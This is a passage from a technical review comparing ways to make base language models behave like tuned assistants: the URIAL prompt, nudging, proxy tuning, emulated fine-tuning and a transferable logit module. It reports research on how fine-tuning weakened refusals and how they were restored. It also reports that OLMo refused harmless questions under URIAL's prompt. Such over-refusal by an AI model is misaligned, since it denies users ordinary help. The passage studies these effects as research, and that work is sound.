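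To separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal, the team asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made the model answer "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal still produced "No", a typical refusal word that here means the request is harmless. The refusal signal therefore seems to promote replies that sound like refusals, regardless of what they mean in context.

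Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harm. The model's first tokens would change completely, so a token comparison would show a large loss of safety, even though the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. They studied only tuned models, so their results don't show which stage of training created the signal. Some of it may come from pretraining, since Chen and colleagues brought a base model's harm scores to zero by correcting only its final layer.

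In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally introduce an assistant's turn at different points in a harmful reply and read the model's hidden states there. These states made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart as the reply went on. The difference was much weaker in the hidden states at the words the model had just written, which are the positions that a token-by-token comparison examines.

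## Can a prompt replace instruction tuning?

If tuning mostly teaches a base model how to present a reply, placing a few well-presented replies before the question might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues based URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment) on this idea. It puts the same text before every request and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The 1,011-token prompt starts with instructions adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt, which describe a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that may decline controversial topics. Three worked examples follow, with questions about how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and types of renewable energy. Every question and answer has a fixed heading, so the prompt reads as a document in which an assistant answers each query. The new request goes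 at the end, and the base model continues the document.

### What each part of an example supplies

The answers in the prompt contain many of the tokens that tuning often shifts:

| Part of the answer | Wording in the examples | Frequently shifted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hello!" | Hello |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry to hear that. However, I cannot assist" | sorry, However, cannot |
| Start of a list | "Here are some ethical and legal techniques", then numbered points | Here, 1 |
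| Reminder or disclaimer | "Remember, violence or harm is not a solution" | Rem |
| Invitation to continue | "Please let me know if you have any other questions!" | Please |

Lin and colleagues use "Thank" as a leading example of a shifted token, but it appears in none of the three answers. The base model therefore either infers part of the assistant's manner from the overall pattern of the answers or does not reproduce it.

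### Results on the original test

Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on just-eval-instruct, the same 1,000 requests as in their token comparison. GPT-4 scored the replies to ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the replies to harmful requests on safety. The averages over all six aspects were:

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version |
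|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The best GPT-4 version scored 4.80. For Llama-2-7b, safety (5.00 against 4.29) accounts for about 90 percent of the tuned model's lead over the prompted base model, which was slightly ahead on helpfulness. Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT and RLHF may matter less than people had believed when the base model is strong.

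The style of the examples seems to matter a great deal. Llama-2-7b averaged 3.18 with ordinary examples, which had answers as bare as "Solar energy, wind energy, …". Choosing examples from a store of 800,000 by their similarity to each request raised the average to 3.72, while URIAL's fixed examples raised it to 4.33.

The prompts in these comparisons differ in more than style, though. URIAL also adds the system prompt and an example of a refusal. Higher safety scores account for a third of its gain over ordinary examples, and without the safety scores, its lead over the retrieved examples shrinks from 0.61 to about 0.32. Its replies were also longer, at 200 words against 87.

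The choice of restyled examples made little difference. Another set of three gave Mistral-7b an average of 4.64, and Llama-2-70b reached 4.62 with a single example. With eight examples, Llama-2-7b's safety score rose to 4.97, but its other scores fell.

### Does the judge reward the style that the prompt requests?

URIAL's system prompt contains instructions to write well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone. The judge's instructions define clarity as good structure, depth as detail, and engagement as a natural, conversational tone. The prompt therefore covers much of what the judge scores, and a high average score may partly reflect that overlap.

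Even the factuality score may depend partly on style. It rose from 3.56 with ordinary examples to 4.16 with URIAL, although neither prompt contained the facts that most questions asked for. The longer format may have led the model to include more of the facts it had learned in training, or GPT-4 may have rated replies as more factual because they were polished.

Human annotators approved 94.1 percent of the explanations GPT-4 gave for its scores, and their choices between pairs of replies matched the GPT judgements 87.8 percent of the time. The scores therefore probably reflect what people prefer. But people may prefer the assistant's style too, and in Raghavendra and colleagues' maths experiment, the judge strongly favoured a chatty model that gave more wrong answers.

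Questions with known answers offer a better check. *Nudging* compares URIAL's prompt with its own method, in which a small tuned model supplies occasional words, on 11 such benchmarks. With Llama-2, URIAL's prompt averaged 47.6 percent and nudging 57.9. (The 11 separate scores for URIAL's prompt average 46.6, so the first figure may be a slip.) Some of the Llama-2-70b results were:

| Benchmark | Base model alone | URIAL's prompt | Nudging | Tuned model |
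|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 10.0% | 47.3% | 46.2% | 48.5% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 26.6% | 63.9% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 42.1% | 39.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 47.7% | 9.2% | 57.4% | 38.3% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 1.3% | 8.7% | 38.7% | 31.3% |

The prompt averaged about ten points below nudging, but it worked well on some tasks and failed badly on others. It matched nudging on maths and beat both nudging and the tuned model on exam questions. The coin and letter puzzles accounted for 63 percent of nudging's total lead, and on the coin puzzle the prompt did much worse than no prompt.

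On just-eval-instruct, where GPT-4o judged the replies, the order reversed. URIAL's prompt scored 4.39 to nudging's 4.24 for Llama-2, and it also led slightly for Gemma-2. We would expect this if judges overrate URIAL's style, but the different tasks in the two kinds of test could also explain it. Nudging also has the advantage of a tuned model, which URIAL doesn't need.

URIAL's prompt failed much more broadly on OLMo-7b, although it works for another family of models. OLMo treated harmless questions as unsafe and refused to answer them, so it got no correct answers on the coin puzzle. On a set of common-sense questions, its score fell from 71.0 percent without the prompt to 3.1 percent with it. Its average over the 11 benchmarks fell from 28.9 to 16.2. One of the prompt's three examples is a refusal and another warns against illegal conduct, so OLMo may have been imitating their caution.

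### The gap grows in newer models and later turns

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared URIAL with official tuned models on MT-Bench. This benchmark asks a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. In all nine pairs of models, the tuned version had the higher average. Six of the pairs show the pattern:

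| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL gave the better first answers only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, the same two models for which Lin and colleagues reported a win. The original result holds on another test but doesn't extend to most other models. GPT-4 is the judge here too, so a bias towards URIAL's style can't explain why the prompt lost.

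The results also count against the idea that a strong enough base model makes tuning unnecessary. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-answer score rose by only 0.10 with URIAL but by 1.59 for the tuned versions. Meta's later tuning seems to have added something that these three examples don't elicit.

URIAL was particularly weak on follow-up questions. Over the nine pairs, the tuned models led by about 0.8 points on the first answer and 2.0 on the second. Lin and colleagues had written that URIAL can handle longer conversations, but they supported this with a case study rather than scores.

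Part of the problem is that each example in the prompt ends after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Their best prompt raised it to 6.71, a point below the tuned model's. Adding the follow-ups to URIAL's examples raised Mistral-7B v0.2's score by only 0.13, although a longer prompt helped it more.

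### Decoding settings account for part of the success

Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. With these settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The examples therefore added only about 0.4 points, and much of the remaining score came from a suitable decoding method. This makes sense because base models often fail by repeating themselves or by sampling an unlikely word and continuing from it.

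The tuned version of the same model performed about equally well under all the decoding settings that Zhao and colleagues tried, but URIAL's replies got worse with unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1. Tuning makes a model's predictions less spread out, so even a random draw usually gives a sensible token. A prompt seems to protect less against bad draws, which matters for any application that needs varied replies.

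### Style is necessary but not sufficient

Zhao and colleagues also took the three examples apart to see which features mattered. These are the scores for first answers:

| What the prompt contains | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with unrelated answers of a suitable type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
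| Questions with answers of an unsuitable type | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Giving the model only the answers worked almost as well as giving it the full examples, which supports Lin and colleagues' emphasis on the form of a reply. The benefit disappeared, though, when the answers had the right style but didn't fit the questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.13 with six examples in which every answer belonged to another question. The model may have learned from these examples that an answer needn't address the question.

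Removing the written rules from URIAL's prompt made no clear difference to Mistral's scores. That test didn't cover harmful requests, where the rules might matter more.

### Prompting and tuning with the same examples

An official chat model was trained on far more than three examples, so its lead doesn't show that changing the weights works better than prompting. To compare the two methods directly, Zhao and colleagues took examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality instructions and answers. They either put the examples in the prompt or used them for SFT.

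On first answers, prompting and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) performed almost equally well for Mistral-7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. So when a developer has only a few dozen good examples, putting them in a prompt can work better than training on them.

Prompting stopped improving after about 10 to 30 examples, while SFT kept improving with more data. SFT also improved second-turn answers, although all the training examples had only one turn. Adding more one-turn examples to the prompt made second-turn answers worse, eventually worse than with no examples. Training seems to have taught a more general habit of answering, while the prompted model followed the format of the examples too closely.

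Choosing the examples carefully helped a little. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples chosen the same way brought it to 7.81. Because they used MT-Bench scores to choose the examples, some of the gain may not carry over to other requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test, the improvements were smaller and less consistent.

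### How much do hints about content give away?

A prompt could fail to bring out a behaviour that the base model can still produce. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* by trying to make base models imitate their tuned versions on 434 short questions about disputed topics (ConflictingQA) and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA.

They measured the similarity of two replies by the words they share, after removing very common words and reducing the rest to their stems:

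similarity(A, B) = number of stems in both replies / number of stems in either reply

If two replies contain 100 different stems between them and share 30, their similarity is 0.30. For each question, Lake and colleagues took five replies from the base model and kept the one most similar to the tuned model's reply. The results for Llama-2-7B on ConflictingQA were:

| Prompt for the base model | Similarity of the best reply |
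|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 |
| URIAL | 0.24 |
| URIAL's questions with the tuned model's answers | 0.26 |
| Similar questions with the tuned model's answers | 0.27 |
| Tuned model's answers plus a content hint for each question | 0.31 |

Different replies from the tuned model to the same question had an average similarity of 0.36. With hints, the base model came even closer on the LIMA questions, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.34. Lake and colleagues conclude that current tuning methods capture useful behaviour already present in the base model and don't extend it.

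Each hint is GPT-4's summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question, so it gives the base model much of the content. In the renewable-energy example, the tuned model lists ten energy sources, and the summary names all ten. The base model still has to write the explanation, but it no longer has to choose what to include, which is a large part of answering an open question. Any words it copies from the hint also raise its similarity score.

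The comparison also favors the base model because it sets the best of five base-model replies against an average pair of tuned replies. On ConflictingQA, the average base-model reply with a hint had a similarity of 0.25, well below 0.36. Picking the best reply is reasonable for testing whether a base model *can* write like its tuned version, but a user normally gets one reply and has no tuned answer to compare it with.

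The results without hints are therefore more relevant to whether a prompt can replace tuning. The best replies with URIAL or the tuned model's example answers reached 0.24 to 0.27, so these prompts closed roughly half to two-thirds of the gap between a plain question and the tuned model's own level. A prompt can reproduce much of the tuned model's style, but the model's choice of content is harder to reproduce.

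### Would a newer base model need less?

The base models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and it is hard to predict how prompting would compare with tuning for later ones. A base model that learned to respond like an assistant during pretraining may need fewer examples in the prompt. But longer post-training, especially for reasoning, gives the tuned model more abilities that a prompt would have to match.

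The very short program that made Olmo3-32B much better at grade-school maths suggests that newer base models can still gain a lot from little information. But a high score on one type of problem doesn't show that a base model could handle conversations, refusals and maths with a single general prompt.

### The cost of a prompt and where it is enough

Tuning takes a lot of computation once, while a prompt adds a little to every request. The longest prompts add a lot if the model has to process them again each time. URIAL's prompt is 1,011 tokens, more than three times as long as a typical 200-word reply. But its text never changes, so a server can process it once, store the results in a key-value cache and reuse them for every user. The server can't do this with retrieved examples, because they differ from request to request.

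A cached prompt still takes up memory and adds computation, because the model uses the stored results to generate each new token. For Llama-2-7b at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about half a gigabyte, and by a rough calculation it adds 4 percent to the arithmetic for each new token. The prompt also fills a quarter of that model's 4,096-token context, but less than 1 percent of Llama-3.1's.

For comparison, *Nudging* reports that the RLHF stage for Tulu 3 405B, a very large open model, took 11,776 hours of H100 graphics processor time. If one processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a 405B model would need about two seconds of processor time to read URIAL's prompt without a cache, so the RLHF stage took as much processor time as roughly 20 million such readings. With a cache, it would take far more requests to match the RLHF stage. The amount of computation alone therefore rarely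 rules out a prompt, and the quality of the replies matters more.

Lin and colleagues developed URIAL at the Allen Institute for AI, which recommends it for trying out models too large to tune cheaply and for checking a base model's progress during pretraining. Both uses fit the evidence, because a developer can accept some bad replies in exchange for a quick result. A prompt is also a sensible way to prototype an assistant's style before paying for training.

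The institute also suggests using URIAL to compare base models fairly, but this is riskier. With the URIAL prompt, Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 on MT-Bench and Llama-2-70B averaged 7.11, mainly because Llama-3-70B did worse on follow-up questions. OLMo's refusals likewise reflect a poor match with the prompt more than a lack of knowledge. A fair comparison would need several prompts for each model.

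The fixed prompt isn't enough for a public assistant. The prompted model gives weaker answers to follow-up questions, and Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still require tuning. Their safety test used direct harmful requests, so a high score doesn't show that the model would withstand users who try to get round its refusals.

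## Can a small tuned model or an add-on steer a large base model?

If tuning changes only a few tokens, a developer could tune one small model and use it to supply those tokens to a much larger base model. Unlike URIAL, which gives the base model the same three examples whatever the user asks, the small model can choose tokens to suit the particular request while the large model is writing.

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh used a small tuned model to steer a large base model. Their method has to predict where the tuned version of the large model would have produced a different token from the base model, without running that tuned version. The small tuned model then has to supply suitable text at those places.

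### Uncertainty shows where to step in

To test whether a base model's uncertainty could guide the method, the team ran replies from large tuned models through their base models, using 200 questions for each of three tasks. They counted a position as needing help if it was shifted, meaning that the token in the reply was not among the base model's top three choices.

For Llama-2-70b on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), the base model's top choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions. These included over 80 percent of the shifted positions. Where the probability was below 0.1, the base and tuned models disagreed more than 90 percent of the time.

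A threshold of 0.5 also selects positions where the base model needs no help. Fei and colleagues don't report what share of positions shifted in these replies. If the share was 7.8 percent, as for the 7B chat model, up to 4.8 of the 11 percentage points would come from positions where the tuned model's token was already in the base model's top three.

The team then checked whether small and large tuned models agree at the shifted positions. The table shows how often the large tuned model's first choice was among the small one's top three:

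| Family | Sizes compared | Grade-school maths | Exam questions (MMLU) | Open instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2 | 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

This test is lenient, because nudging uses only the small model's first choice, not any of its top three. The OLMo models still fail it more than half the time. But agreement may not be essential, since different tokens, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", can each begin a helpful reply.

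### How nudging writes a reply

The base model does most of the writing, and a program decides when to hand over:

1. The base model adds tokens by greedy decoding as long as the probability of its first choice stays at or above a threshold, γ.
2. When the probability falls below γ, the program discards that token and asks the small tuned model to continue the text for up to 16 tokens.
3. If the small model ends the reply within those 16 tokens, the program adds its whole continuation and stops.
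4. Otherwise, the program keeps only the small model's first word, and the base model resumes.

On the standard benchmarks, the team set γ to 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other families. They chose these values for the best results, but performance was fairly stable for γ between 0.2 and 0.5.

The program inserts a whole word because the base model can turn a single token into a different word. When the small Llama-2 model supplied "Sure" without the comma, the base model often turned it into "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Inserting whole words also lets the two models use different tokenisers.

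Besides supplying the opening words, the small model determines when the response ends, a task base models handle badly. It may also write the last 16 tokens. In a maths problem, those tokens can include the final answer, although the earlier working has usually determined it.

In one of the paper's examples, Doxa eats one slice of an apple, her sister eats one more than Doxa, and her brother eats one more than her sister. Llama-2-70b alone calculates 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and then starts repeating the question. With help from Llama-2-7b-chat, the reply begins with "Great" and a proposal to work step by step, then lists one slice for Doxa, two for her sister and three for her brother. It gives the correct total, six, and stops.

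Fei and colleagues describe "Great" and "1." as typical of the inserted words and report that the base model writes most of the facts and reasoning. "Great" has no obvious bearing on the sum, but a numbered list leads the model to work out each person's share before adding, a step it skipped when it answered alone. In another example, 43 students try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. The base model alone answers that 21 missed the cut. When the small model inserts "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model writes out the steps and the reply gives the correct answer, 17.

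### Nudging comes close to some tuned models

The team tested nudging on 11 benchmarks without giving the models any worked examples. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Nudging | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

A large base model combined with a small tuned model outperforms either one alone in every model family, and in most cases the small model supplies only about 10 percent of the words. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4o rated the combined models' replies about as highly as those of the large tuned models.

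The comparison with the large tuned models depends heavily on a few tasks. Two of the 11 benchmarks are the puzzles about coin flips and last letters. The large Llama-2 and Gemma-2 chat models do badly on the coin puzzle because they tend to answer that the chance is 50 percent, even though the question says exactly who flipped the coin. Without the two puzzles, Llama-2-70b-chat would lead nudging by 61.6 to 60.0, and the tuned Gemma-2 model's lead would grow from 4 points to 9. Nudging's advantage with OLMo comes from MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, where nudging scored 71.1 percent and the tuned model 32.8.

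The gains over the base models are also smaller than they look. Gemma-2-27b alone solved just 6.7 percent of the GSM8K problems, but that mostly reflects how it responds to a bare instruction. With URIAL's three examples, none of which is a maths problem, it solved 70.2 percent. Nudging reached 74.6 percent, only slightly higher, and on the MMLU exam questions it scored 66.8 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for the base model with URIAL's examples. A fair estimate of what the small model adds should compare nudging with a well-prompted base model.

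### Helpers from another family

Because nudging exchanges text, it can combine models that don't share a vocabulary. Fei and colleagues used this to pair Gemma-2-27b with small tuned models from other families:

| System | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b alone | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| With OLMo-7b-instruct | 43.3% | 64.4% |
| With Llama-2-7b-chat | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| With Gemma-2-2b-it | 74.6% | 66.8% |
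| Gemma-2-27b's own tuned version | 85.4% | 75.1% |

They emphasise that Gemma-2-27b nudged by Llama-2-7b-chat beats Llama-2-70b-chat, which scored 48.5 and 57.4 percent. This is useful to a developer who has a small tuned model and wants to try it with a newer base model. But Gemma-2-27b is a stronger base model than Llama-2-70b, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well nudging replaces tuning. Gemma-2-2b-it alone solved 63.8 percent of the maths problems, almost as many as Gemma-2-27b did when nudged by Llama-2-7b-chat.

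The choice of helper made little difference on MMLU but changed the maths score by 31 points, which suggests that the helpers supplied more than interchangeable polite phrases. The inserted words probably affect how the base model sets out its calculation, and some may contain part of the calculation.

Within the Gemma-2 family, using a larger base model improved results substantially, but using a larger helper instead of the smallest one hardly improved them. The team takes this as further evidence that tuning adds only minor abilities. The finding supports that conclusion for Gemma-2 on the three benchmarks they used, but their results with Llama-3 are different.

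### Nudging fails when tuning has taught new skills

Nudging improved Llama-3-70b on most benchmarks, but the small tuned model alone often did better than the nudged model. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8b-instruct solved 73.3 percent of the problems, the nudged 70B base model solved 68.5 percent, and the tuned 70B model solved 82.8 percent. On MMLU, the nudged model scored 66.2 percent, compared with 64.9 for the small tuned model and 78.4 for the large one.

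Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's tuning of Llama-3, which included training to improve maths, coding and reasoning. According to Meta's figures, the tuned 8B model scored 51.9 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without any examples, while the 70B base model scored 41.4 percent with examples. The base model, which produced most of the text, was therefore weaker at maths than the small tuned model. Other model families may have the same problem if their developers train heavily for such skills.

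The Llama-3 results also raise doubts about the last-letter puzzle, which partly measures capitalisation, at least for this family of models. The tuned 70B model scored 2.7 percent because it wrote the letters as capitals, and its score rose to 94 percent when the team ignored case.

Nudging can also fail on unusual instructions. When asked for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y, Llama-2-70b alone produced a string of mostly Y-words before repeating itself. With nudging, it introduced such a sentence but then wrote "You are a helpful assistant", a line copied from the prompt. OLMo-7b was uncertain at every token, so the small model wrote the whole reply, which was wrong. This is a single example, and the team leaves open how nudging would handle instructions with several parts or long documents.

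### Adding the difference between two small models

An older approach changes the large model's probabilities at every token. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call it emulated fine-tuning in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and call it proxy tuning.

Both methods run a large base model, a small tuned model and the small model's base version. For each token v, they add the small models' difference in logits to the large model's logit:

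s(v) = s_large base(v) + s_small tuned(v) − s_small base(v)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's prediction by the ratio between the two small ones and rescales the results to sum to one:

P(v) ∝ P_large base(v) × P_small tuned(v) / P_small base(v)

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The correct answer is Paris. The probabilities below are invented, as is the choice of Beijing as the wrong city:

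| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.11 |

Both base models favour the year of birth. After tuning, the small model favours a place instead, but it doesn't favour the right city over the wrong one. Its ratio raises the probability of both cities by the same factor, which steers the large model towards giving a place and leaves its seven-to-one preference for Paris unchanged.

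The separation is this clean only if tuning left the small model's relative probabilities for different cities unchanged. If tuning had also made Beijing more likely relative to the other cities, the ratio would have carried that mistake over to the large model.

Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula by treating tuning as reinforcement learning that rewards good replies and penalises distance from the base model. The best model under those conditions multiplies the base model's probability of each reply y by a factor that depends on its reward, r:

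P_tuned(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula also works in reverse, so any pair of tuned and base models implies a reward, β × log(P_tuned / P_base). Emulated fine-tuning applies the reward implied by the small pair to the large base model. Doing this exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible replies, so the method instead rescales the probabilities at each token, which only approximates the result of tuning with that reward.

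### Most of the gap closes without the large model

With Llama-2-7B-chat and its base version as the small pair, Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 88 percent of the gap between Llama-2-70B and its chat version. This is an average over five measures:

| Measure | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B with proxy tuning | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
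| Grade-school maths | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

The average combines very different results across tasks. Proxy tuning closed only 53 percent of the gap in maths but more than 100 percent on open TruthfulQA questions, where it did better than the large chat model. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone would close about 76 percent of the gap. Most of the reported success therefore comes from comparing a tuned model of any size with a base model that doesn't answer the question. The large base model's contribution is clearest in maths, where adding it raised the small model's score from 23 to 32 percent.

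For specialised skills, steering a large model sometimes did no better than using the small model alone. A 7B code model solved 68.9 percent of one set of programming problems by itself, and Llama-2-13B steered by it solved 65.7 percent. This resembles the Llama-3 result for nudging, in which the small model had learned skills that the large base model lacked.

Mitchell and colleagues separated the effects of model size by combining large and small models both ways, in the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families. Steering a large base model with a small tuned model and its base version recovered nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy from using the large tuned model. Applying a large tuned model's behaviour to a small base model mainly improved helpfulness. So tuning a large model seems to have a benefit that tuning a small one doesn't.

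GPT-4 judged both qualities. In a check of 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators only 61 percent of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements closely and sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them. This suggests that the human labels were less accurate than GPT-4's, but both were quite noisy.

### The first few tokens are not enough

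Proxy tuning changed the base model's first choice of token at 13.5 percent of positions in maths replies and 17.3 percent in replies to open instructions, most often near the start. When Liu and colleagues applied it only to the first few tokens, it had limited effect. A good opening can set the style of a reply, but the base model, Llama-2, tended to fall back into endless repetition without further guidance.

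On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", which fit the stylistic account. Others came from phrases used to reject the premise of a question, such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth", so they can change what the reader believes.

In maths replies, proxy tuning raised the probability of tokens to the left of an equals sign by 0.131 on average, and of those to the right by 0.056. Liu and colleagues conclude that proxy tuning contributes more to choosing the steps than to producing facts. Tokens on the right also had less room to change because they are easier to predict, since the result is fixed once the model has written an expression such as 16 − 3.

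### Cost and access

The methods need different access to the large model and add different amounts of work:

| | Nudging | Proxy tuning | Emulated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models running | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Needed from the large base model | Its text and the probability of its first choice | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Scores for the whole vocabulary |
| Vocabularies | May differ | Must match | Must match |
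| Reported speed at 70B | 0.87 times the base model's throughput | 1.4 to 1.6 times the tuned model's running time | 6.1 tokens a second, or 15.1 with a speed-up, against 9.3 for the 70B model alone |

Nudging is probably faster than proxy tuning by a factor much closer to 1.3 than to the almost 19 that Fei and colleagues measured. In their test, 100 maths problems took 286 seconds with nudging and 5,330 with proxy tuning. But they ran both methods through separate calls to the models, without storing earlier computations, and proxy tuning makes far more calls. In each team's own efficient set-up, nudging takes about 15 percent longer than the base model, and proxy tuning about 50 percent longer than the tuned model, though the hardware differed.

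Speculative decoding speeds up emulated fine-tuning. The small tuned model proposes a block of eight tokens, the large model checks them all in one pass, and the program keeps them up to the first disagreement. This works because the steered 70B model's predictions usually match the small tuned model's. In an example about the calories in cauliflower, one of the few large changes fell on the calorie figure. The small model drafts the reply and the large one corrects it, which is the reverse of nudging.

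On samples of 200 questions from most of the 11 benchmarks, nudging averaged 58.0 percent with Llama-2, and proxy tuning averaged 53.2. With Gemma-2, the averages were 70.9 and 61.2, but more than half of that gap came from the last-letter puzzle, and proxy tuning scored higher on all three maths sets. To save computing resources, Fei and colleagues limited proxy tuning to each model's top 100 tokens, which may have lowered its scores.

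Developers who have the large model's weights can also train it with LoRA, which uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. LoRA training on GSM8K brought Llama-2-70B to 63.0 percent accuracy, compared with 53.9 percent for proxy tuning with a 7B maths model. However, the LoRA training took about 39 hours, while tuning the 7B model took less than three.

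How well a closed model can be steered depends largely on what the company's service allows. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 using only the probabilities of its top five tokens, but the service didn't let them continue a partial reply, so they could change just one token. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent.

### A correction that moves between models

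A developer can also store part of the tuning in a separate module and attach it to another model. Chen and colleagues couldn't do this with their correction to the final layer, because it reads the model's hidden states, and those differ between a 7B and a 13B model. Models in the same family share a vocabulary, however, so the team trained a second version that reads the base model's scores for its top-ranked tokens:

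s_chat − s_base ≈ W × top-k(s_base)

The top-k function keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W is a table of weights that turns those scores into an adjustment for every token. For example, if heading marks and "To" both rank high, W can learn to raise the score of "To". In one test, a k of about 500 worked best. A larger k made the predictions less accurate on the 13B model, probably because the low-ranked scores are mostly noise.

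The researchers learned W from Llama-2-7b and its chat version, then attached it to the 13B base model:

| Llama-2-13b | GSM accuracy | Harmful rate (AdvBench) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.066 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| With W from the 7B model | 0.168 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| With URIAL's prompt | 0.177 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Chat | 0.324 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

W stopped all the harmful replies and recovered two-thirds of the gain on TruthfulQA, but only 40 percent of the gain in maths. URIAL's prompt did about as well in maths without any training. Like the final-layer correction, W also had the advantage of training on questions from the same collections as the test questions.

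The module isn't necessarily small, either. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a full table would contain about a billion weights, roughly 15 percent as many as the 7B model. The test covers two sizes of model from one family, and the two shared much of their pretraining.

Chen and colleagues also used W to repair a model's refusals. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on data known to weaken refusals, which raised its rate of harmful responses on AdvBench from 0 to 96 percent. Attaching W lowered the rate to 8 percent, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only one point. URIAL's prompt lowered the rate only to 93 percent. When the model was instead given milder fine-tuning on general instructions, W reduced the rate from 20 to 5 percent.

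This is good evidence that a simple module can restore refusals to direct harmful requests, though the test had only 100 such requests. The researchers don't report whether the repaired model also refused harmless requests, as it might well do with a module that promotes refusals.

### Three hand-written rules

W still had to learn from a chat model. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, wrote an add-on by hand. They multiplied the base model's prediction by that of a tiny rule-based model and rescaled the result:

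P(v | x) ∝ P_base(v | x) × P_rules(v | x)

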